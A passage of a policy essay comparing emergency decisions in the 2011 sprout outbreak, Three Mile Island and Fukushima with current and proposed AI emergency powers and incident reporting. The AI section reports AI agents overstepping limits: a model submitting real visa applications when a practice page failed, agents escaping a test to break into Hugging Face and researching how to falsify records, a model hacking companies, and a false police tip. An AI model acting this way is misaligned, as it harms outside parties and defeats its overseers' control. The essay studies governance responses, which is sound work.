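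A smaller outbreak near Bordeaux in June then let EFSA compare the seeds behind both outbreaks. On 5 July it identified fenugreek seeds imported from Egypt as the likely link, and the next day the Commission stopped imports of Egyptian seeds for sprouting until 31 October. The European system worked as its designers had intended, in that EFSA assessed the evidence and the Commission quickly adopted a temporary measure, which it later extended.

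### Who paid for the mistake

European farmers claimed losses of up to €417 million a week. The EU eventually paid €227 million to growers of cucumbers, tomatoes, lettuce, courgettes and peppers. Hamburg's statement did not cause all of these losses, because federal authorities had already advised Germans to avoid most of these foods.

German courts treated the two warnings differently. Vegetable growers sued the federal government over its advice, and a Berlin court dismissed their claims. According to the BfR, the court considered the advice adequate given how severe the illness was, and noted that the institutions had pointed out the uncertainty and the reasons for it. The growers withdrew their appeals in 2015 after the higher court agreed.

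That October, a Hamburg court found the city liable to Frunet, a Spanish cooperative whose cucumbers the city had named. Frunet had asked for €2.3 million, according to Food Safety News (2015). In 2017 Hamburg settled, paying Frunet and another Spanish company a mid-six-figure sum each, and Frunet bore most of the legal costs.

Both warnings misidentified the food that caused the outbreak. The federal institutions had said they suspected a broad group of foods, while Hamburg had presented one country's product as an established source. The risk of a lawsuit usefully gives officials a reason to state their doubts, but it might also make them slower to name a dangerous product when they are nearly sure.

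### When to name a source

Nothing in the regulation could have stopped Hamburg from speaking publicly. German states are responsible for food inspection and can make their own statements, and Article 10 encourages authorities to warn the public on reasonable suspicion. The BfR and EFSA could correct Hamburg only after it had spoken. The alert system then sent the error to every member state, although it also distributed the correction. Outside experts and German politicians criticised the state-by-state investigation for slowing the search, but a state government was the first to name sprouts.

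A central body with the power to silence the states might therefore have prevented the cucumber mistake but also delayed the correct warning about sprouts. Each day of delay could have made more people ill, because people were still eating the sprouts.

Even a correct warning on 26 May would have prevented only some of the illness. Patients typically fell ill about eight days after eating the sprouts, and the number of people falling ill peaked on 22 May, so most had eaten them by the middle of the month. Officials could not have known this at the time because hospital reports arrive days late, but they did know that the federal advice already covered cucumbers. Naming Spain therefore gave most German shoppers little extra protection, and some may have concluded that salad from other countries was safe again.

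The quality of the evidence was a better guide than how quickly it arrived. Hamburg had found bacteria on a cucumber but had not matched them to the patients. Lower Saxony's evidence was stronger, even without any bacteria, because officials there had linked people who fell ill in different places to one supplier, which a chance contamination would be unlikely to explain. Hamburg could have withdrawn the cucumbers the same day, said that they carried a dangerous strain, and added that a test would show within days whether that strain was making people ill. Spanish growers would probably still have lost sales, but shoppers would have known that the search was not over.

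## Nuclear accidents: one event, different national decisions

Officials near a damaged reactor face the same problem as Hamburg but have less time, because they have to move people before radioactive gas arrives. After the accident at Fukushima in Japan in March 2011, several governments had to respond in the same week, and they made different decisions. That makes Fukushima the nearest thing to a controlled test of what shapes emergency decisions. By then, regulators were working with rules prompted by the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in the United States.

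### Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979 a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, cooling water escaped, and part of a reactor core melted. Two days later a helicopter crew measured 1,200 millirems of radiation an hour above the plant's chimney. Officials at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal safety regulator, had just calculated that people on the ground might be receiving the same dose, so they took the reading as confirmation. They did not realise that it came from directly above the chimney, where the radioactive gas had barely begun to disperse, and they recommended an immediate evacuation.

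The governor, Richard Thornburgh, took the narrower step of advising pregnant women and preschool children within five miles to leave. This advice covered only a few thousand people, but a survey for the NRC later estimated that about 144,000 people living within 15 miles had left. Some were probably relatives accompanying pregnant women, but most of those who left lived more than five miles away.

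Over the weekend other NRC officials feared that hydrogen trapped in the reactor would explode. They thought radiation was splitting the cooling water and producing the oxygen that hydrogen needs to burn. There was never a danger of that explosion, because the surplus hydrogen combined with any oxygen that formed and turned it back into water. News agencies learned of the fear on Saturday evening, and officials again discussed a large evacuation.

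President Carter appointed a commission under John Kemeny, the president of Dartmouth College, to investigate. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island concluded that NRC officials had themselves raised public anxiety with both mistakes, and had made no effort afterwards to tell people the explosion scare was groundless. It thought the amount of news coverage was justified, but found that confused official sources and reporters' poor understanding had served the public badly. The main effect on health was mental distress, which for most people did not last. According to the NRC's *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident*, the small releases of radiation had no detectable effect on anyone's health.

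So it was the regulator that made the risk seem greater, and the press mostly passed on what it heard. Matters improved when Carter sent a senior NRC engineer, Harold Denton, to the site to speak for the government about the reactor.

### What changed after 1979

Before the accident, the NRC had required plans for protecting the public only within a small zone around each plant, which at Three Mile Island had a radius of two miles. State and local plans used different systems for classifying accidents. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island recommended that no new plant get an operating licence until the federal emergency agency had approved the state's plan.

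In 1980 the NRC began requiring plans for evacuating or sheltering people within about 10 miles of a nuclear plant, and for controlling contaminated food and water within about 50. It also adopted four standard classes of emergency. Each has *triggers*, observable conditions fixed in advance that permit or require emergency action. An operator who sees a listed fault must declare the matching emergency without first debating how worried to be. The EPA's guidelines recommend protecting people who could otherwise receive a dose of 1 rem, or 1,000 millirems.

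The NRC expanded a new programme of resident inspectors, who work full-time at a plant. Within nine months of the accident, the companies also set up their own inspection body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, according to the Nuclear Energy Institute's *Lessons From the 1979 Accident at Three Mile Island*. They had a selfish reason to police one another, since a bad accident at any plant could turn the public against all of them.

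American orders for new reactors were already declining before the Three Mile Island accident, which people often blame for ending construction. *After Fukushima*, an article on the British and Japanese nuclear industries, notes that the last successful order dated from 1973, six years earlier. Utilities cancelled all the later orders, many of them before the accident, as costs rose and demand for electricity grew more slowly than expected. The publicity probably made the decline worse. American companies did not complete a newly ordered reactor again until 2023.

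### The American 50-mile zone

On 11 March 2011 a tsunami about 14 metres high hit the Fukushima Daiichi plant, which was protected against a surge of only 5.7 metres. The plant lost the power it needed for cooling, and over the following days three reactors melted and several buildings exploded. Japan ordered people within 3 km to leave, then widened the zone to 10 km and later 20 km, and told those between 20 and 30 km away to stay indoors.

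At first, NRC analysts said that Japan's measures matched what the United States would do, based on the radiation levels Japan was reporting. On 16 March the agency advised Americans within 50 miles (80 km) to leave, basing its advice on what the plant might release rather than what it had already released.

The NRC (2011) explained the change three months later in a letter to Senator Jim Webb, who had asked for the assumptions behind it. Its staff had run a computer model twice. For the first run, they assumed that the containment around one reactor had failed completely and that radioactive material escaped unfiltered for 10 hours. For the second, they assumed partial melting in two reactors and the destruction of all the used fuel in the cooling pool at another reactor, Unit 4.

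The first run projected a dose of 95 rem at 10 miles and 8.1 rem at 50 miles, where the staff had set the model to stop. The dose at 50 miles was still eight times the EPA's guideline, so the calculation did not show that people would be safe there. Scientific American's *It's Not Just Fukushima* reports that the NRC was considering a 50-mile evacuation by 12 March, before it made either calculation, so the modelling may have supported a distance officials already had in mind.

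The NRC's chairman, Gregory Jaczko, defended the advice. His staff had little contact with Japanese officials who knew the state of the plant. The Unit 4 pool turned out to be in better condition than they had feared, but the three reactors were in worse. Japan had since raised its estimate of the radiation released and extended its protective measures beyond 20 km. This is a fair defence of a precaution taken in the first week, but a weaker one of keeping the advice in place until June. By then, as Jaczko wrote, the accident had become a slow, long-term release instead of the sudden one his staff had modelled.

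The advice was also easy to follow, because few Americans lived in the area and most could leave. About two million people lived within 50 miles of the plant, and moving them all would itself have been dangerous. A distance that suits foreign visitors may therefore be wrong for residents. Jaczko nevertheless wrote that the NRC would give the same advice in similar circumstances in the United States, where some 17 million people lived within 50 miles of the Indian Point plant near New York City.

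Webb did at least get an answer that listed the assumed wind speeds hour by hour, so outsiders could check the modelling.

### Britain's worst cases

The British prime minister asked whether British people should leave Tokyo, more than 200 km from the Fukushima plant. The chief scientific adviser, John Beddington, called together the Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies (SAGE), an expert panel that the government assembles for each crisis under a procedure written in advance. The software engineer Martyn Thomas reproduced the minutes in *JB's advice about Fukushima* (2013).

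SAGE first met on 13 March, and had to rely on websites and international organisations because it was getting no information directly from Japan. Its members thought cooling would most likely keep the releases modest. In their "reasonable worst case", cooling failed, a reactor vessel burst, an explosion threw radioactive material 500 metres into the air, and wind and rain brought some of it down on Tokyo. Even then, they expected very little to reach the city, and people could protect themselves by staying indoors while it passed. They noted that, after the far larger release at Chernobyl in 1986, there was no evidence that evacuating people beyond 30 km would have significantly reduced the harm from direct exposure.

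Under this reasoning, if Tokyo would be safe even in the worst case, SAGE could decide without knowing how likely that case was.

The method depends on choosing a bad enough case. On 13 March SAGE heard that three of the six reactors were shut for maintenance and posed no threat, but on 15 March the building of one of them, Unit 4, exploded. *British ministers 'spooked' by chief scientific advisor* (Wright, 2011) reported that events had overtaken Beddington's most pessimistic forecast within a day of his briefing the Cabinet, and that this delayed advice to leave the Tokyo area. At its next meeting SAGE added an "enhanced" worst case, with releases from three reactors and from used fuel equivalent to six more reactors, but it did not change its advice on Tokyo.

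The government's public message was less clear. On 17 March it told British people in Tokyo to "consider leaving". Tozen Union's *18 March, 1600hrs, British Embassy Briefing* contains notes of a telephone briefing in which Beddington said the reason was disrupted transport and supplies, not radiation. Britain had also adopted the 80 km zone, mainly because of the used fuel at Unit 4. Beddington dismissed as implausible a scenario in which every reactor and pool failed in bad weather, although SAGE had studied a similar one. According to domain-b's *UK was set for ‘worst case scenario’ at Fukushima* (2011), which draws on documents obtained by *The Guardian*, officials had used a scenario bigger than Chernobyl to plan how to distribute iodine pills and screen air passengers.

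The Foundation for Science and Technology's *The Japanese earthquake, tsunami and nuclear accident* (2011) reports that, two months later, Beddington said the media had "inevitably panicked" but people accepted the advice because he had discussed the evidence openly. He held several conference calls with British residents, and the embassy published the transcripts. Beddington was judging his own performance, but *Calm Words from London*, an article on a Japanese website, also calls the British response one of the calmest.

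A calm public response also suited a government that planned eight new nuclear stations. In *Revealed*, Edwards (2011) published emails in which a business department official contacted nuclear companies on 13 March to agree a common message. The official wrote that they needed to "quash any stories trying to compare this to Chernobyl". A month later Japan raised the accident's rating to level 7 on the international scale, the same as Chernobyl. The government said that the official was junior and had no influence on ministers. Nothing in the emails suggests that SAGE altered its science, but they show officials trying to weaken a danger signal before they knew how bad the accident was.

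### Two reviews and two decisions

On 14 March Britain and Germany both ordered reviews of their own reactors. Britain kept its reactors running during its review. The German government and the states with nuclear plants agreed to shut the country's seven oldest reactors for three months.

The reviews appeared within two days of each other in May. In *Japanese earthquake and tsunami*, Mike Weightman (2011), the chief inspector of nuclear installations, saw no reason to curtail British operations. Britain is about 1,000 miles from the edge of a tectonic plate, and its reactors have different designs from Fukushima's. He recommended further work on flooding and back-up supplies, and he left nuclear policy to politicians. An outside panel of technical advisers assisted him, but he was judging a system that his own office ran, and one of his conclusions praised the industry's safety culture.

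Germany's Reactor Safety Commission, a long-established expert group, reached similar technical findings. The German Environment Ministry's *Reactor Safety Commission-report about nuclear power plants* explains that Fukushima had inadequate protection against a tsunami expected about once in 1,000 years. German plant designs allowed for floods expected about once in 100,000 years and earthquakes expected once in 10,000, and the plants had better emergency power. The experts found no consistent link between a plant's age and its safety, because operators had added safety systems to older reactors. This weakened the case for closing the oldest seven. However, the experts had to invent some of their criteria because they had no time to derive them, and no plant got the top grade on everything.

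Their report did not recommend any closures. When it was published, the environment minister, Norbert Röttgen, indicated that the seven reactors might stay shut anyway, according to DW.

Chancellor Angela Merkel had meanwhile appointed a 17-member Ethics Commission for Safe Energy Supply. Its members included a cardinal, a Protestant bishop, business leaders and Ortwin Renn, who co-developed the social amplification framework. In *Germany's energy transition* (2011), the commission wrote that the risks of nuclear energy had not changed since Fukushima, but that people's perception of them had. It recommended closing every German reactor within a decade.

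The members disagreed about why. Some rejected nuclear power outright, arguing that nobody can weigh a disaster with no limits in space or time against ordinary costs. Others were willing to compare risks, but thought that Germany had safer alternatives. Both groups denied that a rational person must judge a risk only by multiplying the size of a disaster by its probability. Fukushima had also given them new evidence that experts can be wrong, because a technically advanced country had relied on wrong assumptions about the height of a tsunami.

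Parliament passed the exit law on 30 June by a large majority. The seven reactors and an eighth, Krümmel, never reopened, and the last German reactors closed in April 2023. In 2013 a court ruled that the state of Hesse had acted unlawfully when it ordered the temporary closure of two of the seven, partly because it had not given the operator a hearing.

### The cost of leaving

*The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out* (Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha, 2022) estimated that the closures cost society €3–8 billion a year. The study used hourly records from power plants to train a model that predicted which plants would have run if the reactors had stayed open. It found that coal plants and imported electricity had mainly replaced the lost nuclear power, and that most of the cost came from deaths caused by air pollution from burning fossil fuels. An earlier version of the study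 (Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha, 2019) had put the cost at about $12 billion a year, so the estimate is sensitive to method.

If a German accident would cost €500 billion, well above the Japanese government's own estimates for Fukushima, closing the reactors would pay for itself only if it removed a 0.6–1.6% chance of disaster every year. The study covers the closure of ten reactors, according to the Toulouse School of Economics' *The costs of nuclear phase-out in Germany*. If each had a one-in-10,000 chance a year of an earthquake stronger than its design allowed for, and every such earthquake caused a disaster, their combined risk would be about 0.1% a year. Human error, terrorism and other causes would add to that. Someone who counts each euro of catastrophe as ten ordinary euros would need closure to remove only a 0.06–0.16% chance each year, and could defend the exit on those terms.

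Defenders of the exit also reply that it began before Fukushima. In 2000 the government and the power companies agreed to limit the reactors' lifetimes, which would have closed the last of them in the early 2020s. Merkel's government extended those lifetimes in 2010, and after Fukushima it roughly restored the older timetable. On this view, the extension was the hasty decision, and only some of the harm is due to the reaction of March 2011. That changes which politicians are responsible, but the number of deaths from coal smoke is the same.

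The appeal to values is a better defence, since governments may weigh catastrophes more heavily than ordinary deaths. But the Ethics Commission attached conditions, writing that Germany could not simply replace nuclear power with fossil fuels or with nuclear electricity bought from its neighbours. According to Jarvis and colleagues, most of the replacement came from coal and imports. By the commission's own test, Germany closed the reactors before safer replacements were ready.

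### Evacuation in Japan

Japan had to respond to the accident itself, with poor information and amid the tsunami's destruction. About 80,000 people left the 20 km zone and other areas, according to the Nuclear Decommissioning Authority's *11 March 2011*. The evacuation also did harm. Dozens of patients from one hospital near the plant died during or soon after a chaotic transfer. Officials in Fukushima prefecture have since attributed more than 2,300 deaths to the aftermath of the disaster, including exhaustion, interrupted medical care and suicide. That count includes people displaced by the earthquake and tsunami, so the evacuation did not cause all of the deaths. The United Nations' scientific committee on radiation has documented no harm to residents' health that it could attribute directly to radiation.

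Some of that absence may be due to the evacuation, which kept people's doses down. Moving healthy families was a reasonable precaution, but it was still a mistake to treat frail patients the same way, because moving them by bus without proper care was dangerous whatever the radiation level.

On 25 March the head of Japan's Atomic Energy Commission, Shunsuke Kondo, gave the prime minister a worst-case scenario in which people as far as 250 km away, including those in Tokyo, might need or want to leave. The government did not release it until the following year. It was more pessimistic than SAGE's, so the British conclusion about Tokyo was less certain than Beddington made it sound.

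According to de Saille and Matanle, investigators found serious faults in Japan's nuclear regulation and scientific advice, and the public lost trust in both scientists and the government. The old regulator belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power, much as Britain's agriculture ministry had been responsible for both farmers and food safety. In September 2012 Japan replaced the regulator with an independent Nuclear Regulation Authority.

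### What the comparison can prove

The table covers three governments that were responding from a distance.

| | United States | Britain | Germany |
|---|---|---|---|
| First main decision | Americans to leave a 50-mile zone | No radiation reason to leave Tokyo; reactors at home keep running | Seven reactors at home shut for three months |
| Expert work beforehand | Two model runs on hypothetical releases | Worst cases for Tokyo; review of reactors came later | None published; review came later |
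| Main public voice | Chairman of the regulator | Chief scientific adviser | Chancellor |
| Next big election | November 2012 | Scottish, Welsh and local votes in May 2011 | Baden-Württemberg, 13 days after the shutdown |
| Opinion on nuclear power | Divided | Divided, little lasting change | Strong, organised opposition |

It is fairly safe to conclude that publicity about a disaster does not dictate the response. *Policy Shock* reports similar variety after other accidents. Kasperson wrote in *The social amplification of risk and low-level radiation* (2012) that understanding the recent changes in nuclear policy requires studying both amplification and attenuation. That fits a week in which German politicians treated the accident as a warning about their own reactors while a British official tried to stop the comparison with Chernobyl.

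It is much harder to say which difference mattered. Having a standing body of experts can't be the whole explanation, because all three countries had one. Britain and Germany got similar technical findings in the same week, so their disagreement arose mostly in risk management, not risk assessment. The order of events did differ. SAGE reported before ministers decided about Tokyo, whereas the German experts reported two months after the reactors had closed.

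Lasting public opposition seems to have mattered more to the German decision than the election, which is the popular explanation, because the policy continued long after the vote. In support of the election explanation, Bellona (2011) reports that Merkel's popularity had already suffered because of her support for nuclear power, and *'A Reliable Energy Supply' Without Nuclear Power* (2011) says that even her allies accused her of playing politics. Her party still lost Baden-Württemberg, which it had governed since 1953, to a coalition led by the Greens. In May, more than 100,000 people demonstrated for a faster exit, according to DW's *No delay* (2011). In Britain, by contrast, PoliticsHome's *Where was the Fukushima effect* found that the share of people wanting to keep or expand nuclear power was 46% in 2010 and 44% in 2013.

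National interest doesn't fully explain the different decisions either. France gets most of its electricity from nuclear power and had a strong reason to play the accident down, yet its advice on Tokyo was more cautious than Britain's. The governments were also answering different questions, and telling a few thousand citizens to leave a foreign region is a much smaller step than closing reactors at home. Britain and the United States soon gave the same advice about the zone around the plant.

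The comparison is therefore good evidence that institutions and politics affect how governments respond to news coverage, but weak evidence for the effect of any particular institution. The British example is especially hard to interpret because SAGE's calm advice was also what the government would have preferred to hear. Nobody knows whether ministers would have listened as readily if Beddington had told them to evacuate the embassy.

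## Emergency powers for AI, in force and proposed

When the reactors at Fukushima failed, American nuclear regulators had written triggers, inspectors at every plant and the legal power to shut a plant down. Neither the United States nor the European Union has all three for AI. The EU can order a dangerous model off its market. California collects incident reports but can't stop a model. The US federal government has voluntary commitments, several bills Congress has not passed, and the export controls it used against Anthropic in June 2026.

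### What is already law

The EU's AI Act comes closest to the European system for food. It created a scientific panel of independent experts, who can send the European Commission a *qualified alert* if they suspect that a general-purpose AI model poses a concrete risk across the Union. The alert must state the facts and reasons, but the Commission doesn't have to act on it. The Commission can demand documents, and it can test the model or appoint outside experts to test it. It can then require the company to reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

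Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these powers with fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (The Next Web, August 2026). The Act sets no expiry date for restrictions. A company normally gets a hearing before a restriction is imposed. If urgency rules that out, officials must hear the company soon afterwards and promptly review the measure. That is a looser deadline than the one in European food law, which allows 10 working days to confirm an urgent ban.

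It is less clear what companies must report. Makers of the most powerful models must tell the Commission's AI Office about serious incidents without undue delay. The Act's definition covers death or injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of fundamental rights and serious harm to property, and the July break-in at Hugging Face arguably involved none of these. The Commission's guidance adds cybersecurity breaches but isn't binding. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) reports that OpenAI told the AI Office about the break-in anyway, and that the office found the disclosure insufficient and began to investigate.

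The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025) requires developers of frontier models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The law's stated reason is that timely reports let the government respond to emerging risks. The reports are exempt from the state's public records law, but the office must publish an anonymised summary each year from 2027. Similar laws in New York and Illinois, with a 72-hour deadline, take effect at the start of 2027.

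All three states define a critical safety incident in the same way. The only category that doesn't require actual harm covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to elicit deception, in a way that shows "materially increased catastrophic risk". Arnold and Llerena thought in July that the break-in might meet parts of this definition but probably not the requirement of increased risk. METR's later finding that agents had researched how to falsify their records strengthens the evidence of deception, but it doesn't settle whether the risk of catastrophe had increased. Arnold and Llerena object that a company must know whether the risk has increased before it has to file, although reports are meant to help officials find that out.

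None of these state laws lets officials shut down a model.

### What the White House asks for

The federal government has moved quickly since September, but almost entirely through agreements with companies. On 29 September, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's name for AI. Reuters reported on 3 December, in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. The minimum standards for companies' internal controls are due a month later, so the first auditors may start work before they have standards to audit against.

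In October the White House task force, called the Super Intelligence Force, said that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models and quickly remedy any harm. It put Emil Michael, a senior defence official, in charge of designing the reporting process. The disclosure demand goes further than existing law, since Fischer and Presta found no federal statute that clearly requires companies to report when a model breaks out of a test.

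The most precise federal document is a set of voluntary practices for handling incidents while companies train and test AI agents, published in mid-October by the standards agency NIST, the NSA and the cybersecurity agency CISA. It defines a *control incident* as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise the limits its operator set, even if nobody outside the company is harmed. A *near miss* is an event that created a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident but did not become one. After an incident, the company should preserve the evidence, reconstruct what the agents did, find the root cause and strengthen its controls before restarting the system.

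### Twenty visa applications

An episode that Anthropic disclosed in October shows what such reports can add. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes how Anthropic told a model to fill out a practice copy of a US government form. When the practice page failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted it there. It filed 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August. The department processed none of them and said that nobody had compromised its systems. Anthropic itself reported the episode to the government.

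Without that report, officials would probably have seen only some badly completed forms. There was no victim to complain and nothing for a reporter to notice. But the episode showed that a test could reach a live government website, and that the model would carry on there when its practice page failed. This happened in two separate months. An official could then ask other companies whether their tests could reach real websites too, which is a smaller step than ordering a shutdown.

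No law in force clearly required the report, but under the voluntary federal practices the episode looks like a control incident. Hoefer distinguishes a control incident from a jailbreak, in which a person tries to make the model misbehave. The two can produce similar headlines but need different remedies, so a shared definition may help officials resist a misleading story.

Voluntary reporting shows which companies are candid, and those may not be the companies with the most accidents. A company that discloses 20 small failures can look worse than one that has not searched its records. Voluntary reporting can also be slow. Hoefer describes another case, in which an Anthropic model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July. The company noticed in late September and told the police in early October. Fischer and Presta report that OpenAI waited a month to tell Australia that one of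 its agents had breached a Medicare statistics portal, and then emailed a general public inbox. Google did not disclose that its Gemini model had hacked three companies during an outside laboratory's test until *The Wall Street Journal* asked, nearly two months later.

Publicity helped in the Google case, but journalists can't ask about every test. A fixed deadline would also have required OpenAI to give early notice in Australia, where it later apologised for waiting until it had finished its internal investigation.

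### What governments propose

SB 1047, the California bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, included a shutdown requirement. *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* (Kuang, 2026) reports that he ordered officials to explore the idea again after the summer's incidents. The resulting recommendations appeared on 18 November. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) describes a state power to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency, along with baseline safety standards and independent testing during training, development and deployment.

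Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026) reports that California would use a proposed shutdown power if a company refused to contain a system itself. Companies would have 48 hours instead of 15 days to report critical safety incidents, and would have to show they can shut down their models. Newsom has already signed laws that set up a register of AI auditors and standards for them. The other measures need legislation, which lawmakers can propose from 7 December.

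In the U.S. Congress, the posted draft of the AI Kill Switch Act applies to AI systems whose training used computing power worth more than $100 million. The company must also have earned at least $500 million from the technology in the previous year. The homeland security secretary could order it to restrict or shut down a system after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred. There are four kinds:

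- The system sabotages a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- Its unintended conduct kills at least 10 people or does at least $100 million of economic damage.
- It hides an ability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- It escapes control, which includes pursuing a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

The company could ask the secretary to reconsider within 48 hours of an order, but the order would stay in force meanwhile. If the secretary didn't answer within five days, the request would fail. The company could also go to a federal appeals court. Disobeying an order would cost up to $20 million a day, and other violations up to $2 million. The draft requires any order to be proportionate but includes no expiry date or automatic review.

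The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) sets time limits more carefully. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, sponsored the bill, and the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the office of Rep. Trahan, a Democrat, explains it. The bill would cover any company that has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, regardless of the company's revenue. Larger developers would have extra duties, and the largest would have to retain a government-licensed auditor with access to their records at any time. An auditor who found an "imminent catastrophic risk" would have 72 hours to refer it to the commerce secretary.

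The secretary could then issue a provisional order, even before anyone had prepared a technical assessment, which would last at most 45 days. A final order would require a written finding and last 90 days, so the government could restrict a model for at most 135 days before it had to make a new finding based on the facts at that time. Each order would state the conditions for lifting it. A company that requested a hearing within 10 days would get a decision within 30 days of its request, and the government would have to justify the order. Violating an order could cost $10 million a day, and wilful violators could go to prison for up to 10 years.

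These protections are strong compared with those of June, when the commerce secretary's letter had no end date, but they still have gaps. The secretary could appoint the hearing officer, and courts could hear only constitutional claims against a provisional order until a final one replaced it. A government could therefore withdraw a model for six weeks, more than twice as long as the June order lasted, and let the order lapse without having to defend it in court against any other claim.

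The bill would also bar federal officials, including the president, from restricting a frontier model by any other route because of imminent catastrophic risk. This limit might not have prevented the June order, because the letter relied on the risk that foreign military intelligence would use the models. A future government could word its orders to avoid the limit.

Other proposals are less developed. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) announced the outline of a SAFE AI Act on 19 November. The outline includes incident reporting, outside checks, civil penalties and "targeted emergency authority" over models that pose "a serious and immediate danger", but the legislative text is still to come. In September, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) described a Senate draft with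 a power to block models. Talks had stalled by the end of that month, according to *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026). In Britain, TechRound reported that 11 members of parliament had backed an amendment that would let ministers turn off AI systems or data centres that posed a "catastrophic risk".

The federal bills also differ on what states may do. The SAFE AI Act would let states adopt stricter rules. The FRONTIER Act would stop them from imposing their own duties on developers to disclose risks, undergo audits or report incidents, but it doesn't list shutdown powers among the state measures it would bar. California might therefore keep a power to stop a model but lose the reports that would help it decide when to do so.

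### The rules compared

The table sets the rules against the arrangements that helped in chemical, food and nuclear emergencies. Only the first two rows are law.

| Rule | Assessor separate from decider | Independent investigator | Provisional measures with review | Triggers fixed in advance | Published evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Partly; the panel can alert, but the Commission evaluates and decides | No; the Commission may appoint outside experts | Prompt review of urgent measures, no expiry date | Broad terms such as "serious incident" | No general duty |
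| California SB 53 | No power to order a shutdown | No | No power to order a shutdown | For reports only | Anonymised yearly summary |
| Federal accord and practices (voluntary) | Outside auditors, hired by the companies | No | No orders | Definitions of incidents and near misses | Reports go to agencies |
| California recommendations (proposed) | Licensed auditors test, the state decides | None announced | None announced | "Emergency", undefined in the announcement | Not settled |
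| AI Kill Switch Act (proposed) | No | No; the department checks compliance itself | Reconsideration on request, no expiry date | Yes, four kinds of incident | Report to Congress |
| FRONTIER Act (proposed) | Partly; auditors refer, the secretary decides | No | Yes, 45 and then 90 days | Defined harm, but a vague test of urgency | Final orders, with redactions |
| SAFE AI Act outline (proposed) | Outside checks promised | None announced | None announced | "Serious and immediate danger", undefined in the announcement | Not settled |

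The clearest gap is the lack of an independent investigator. Auditors check a company's safety work before and after an accident, so they may have to explain why they missed the cause. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) avoids this conflict.

The FRONTIER Act is also too vague about urgency. It defines a catastrophic risk fairly tightly, as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. But it defines an "imminent" one only as "present or impending". A model that might help an attacker next year could count as a present risk, because the risk exists today even if the attack is months away.

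A high but vague standard can also encourage exaggeration, as the legal test of "great and imminent peril" did at Love Canal. An official who wants two weeks to test a jailbreak might likewise have to call the jailbreak a catastrophe.

### Fixed triggers and new dangers

The best argument for fixing triggers in advance is that people can agree on them before they know which company or government will benefit. Rozenshtein called the June order a "standardless" letter that rested on contested facts and personality conflicts. He noted that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had asked days earlier for the government to have the power to block models that outside assessors found unacceptably risky, with protection against political favouritism. LawAI, a research institute, argued that even if the June decision was justified, the government's hurried search for a legal basis showed that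 Congress should legislate soon.

The objection is that lawmakers can list only the dangers they have thought of. Nuclear engineers know most of the ways a reactor can fail, because reactor designs change slowly and similar reactors have run for decades. Nobody has a comparable list for AI agents. The next table applies existing and proposed triggers to three events from 2026, though lawyers could dispute several of the entries.

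| Trigger | Fable 5 jailbreak | Hugging Face break-in | Visa applications |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 report (law) | No | Arguably not | No |
| EU serious-incident report (law) | Probably not | Unclear | Probably not |
| Federal "control incident" (voluntary) | No, a person caused it | Yes | Apparently |
| AI Kill Switch Act order (proposed) | Probably not | Unclear | Probably not |
| FRONTIER Act order (proposed) | Arguable | Arguable | No |

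The Kill Switch Act, which many people promoted as an answer to the break-in, might not cover it. The Act covers only incidents that happen "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", and OpenAI's agents were taking part in a structured test. A government lawyer could argue that the test ended when the agents left its controlled environment, but a judge could disagree, and neither side should have to guess in an emergency. The exclusion is worth keeping because it protects companies that deliberately provoke bad behaviour in order to study it, but lawmakers could lift it whenever a system affects someone outside the test.

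The draft also requires an incident to have already occurred. That would stop an official from shutting down a model because of a rumour, but it would also prevent action on a reliable warning. In the June case, Amazon had shown that someone could misuse Fable 5, but not that anyone had.

The FRONTIER Act allows action on a risk, but its definition leaves the main dispute of June unsettled for another reason. It counts help with a cyber weapon only if that help is "not publicly available", and Anthropic would say that other public models offered the same help. However, the bill separately excludes information that people can get from a source *other than* a foundation model, which suggests that help from a rival's chatbot may not count as publicly available.

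One reply to the objection is to add a general power for unforeseen dangers. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *A Blueprint for Federal AI Governance* proposes one for threats that outpace existing standards, with prompt court review. The whole scheme would end after nine years unless Congress renewed it. A general power restores some of the discretion that triggers are meant to limit, so the speed of the review matters more than how carefully Congress words the power.

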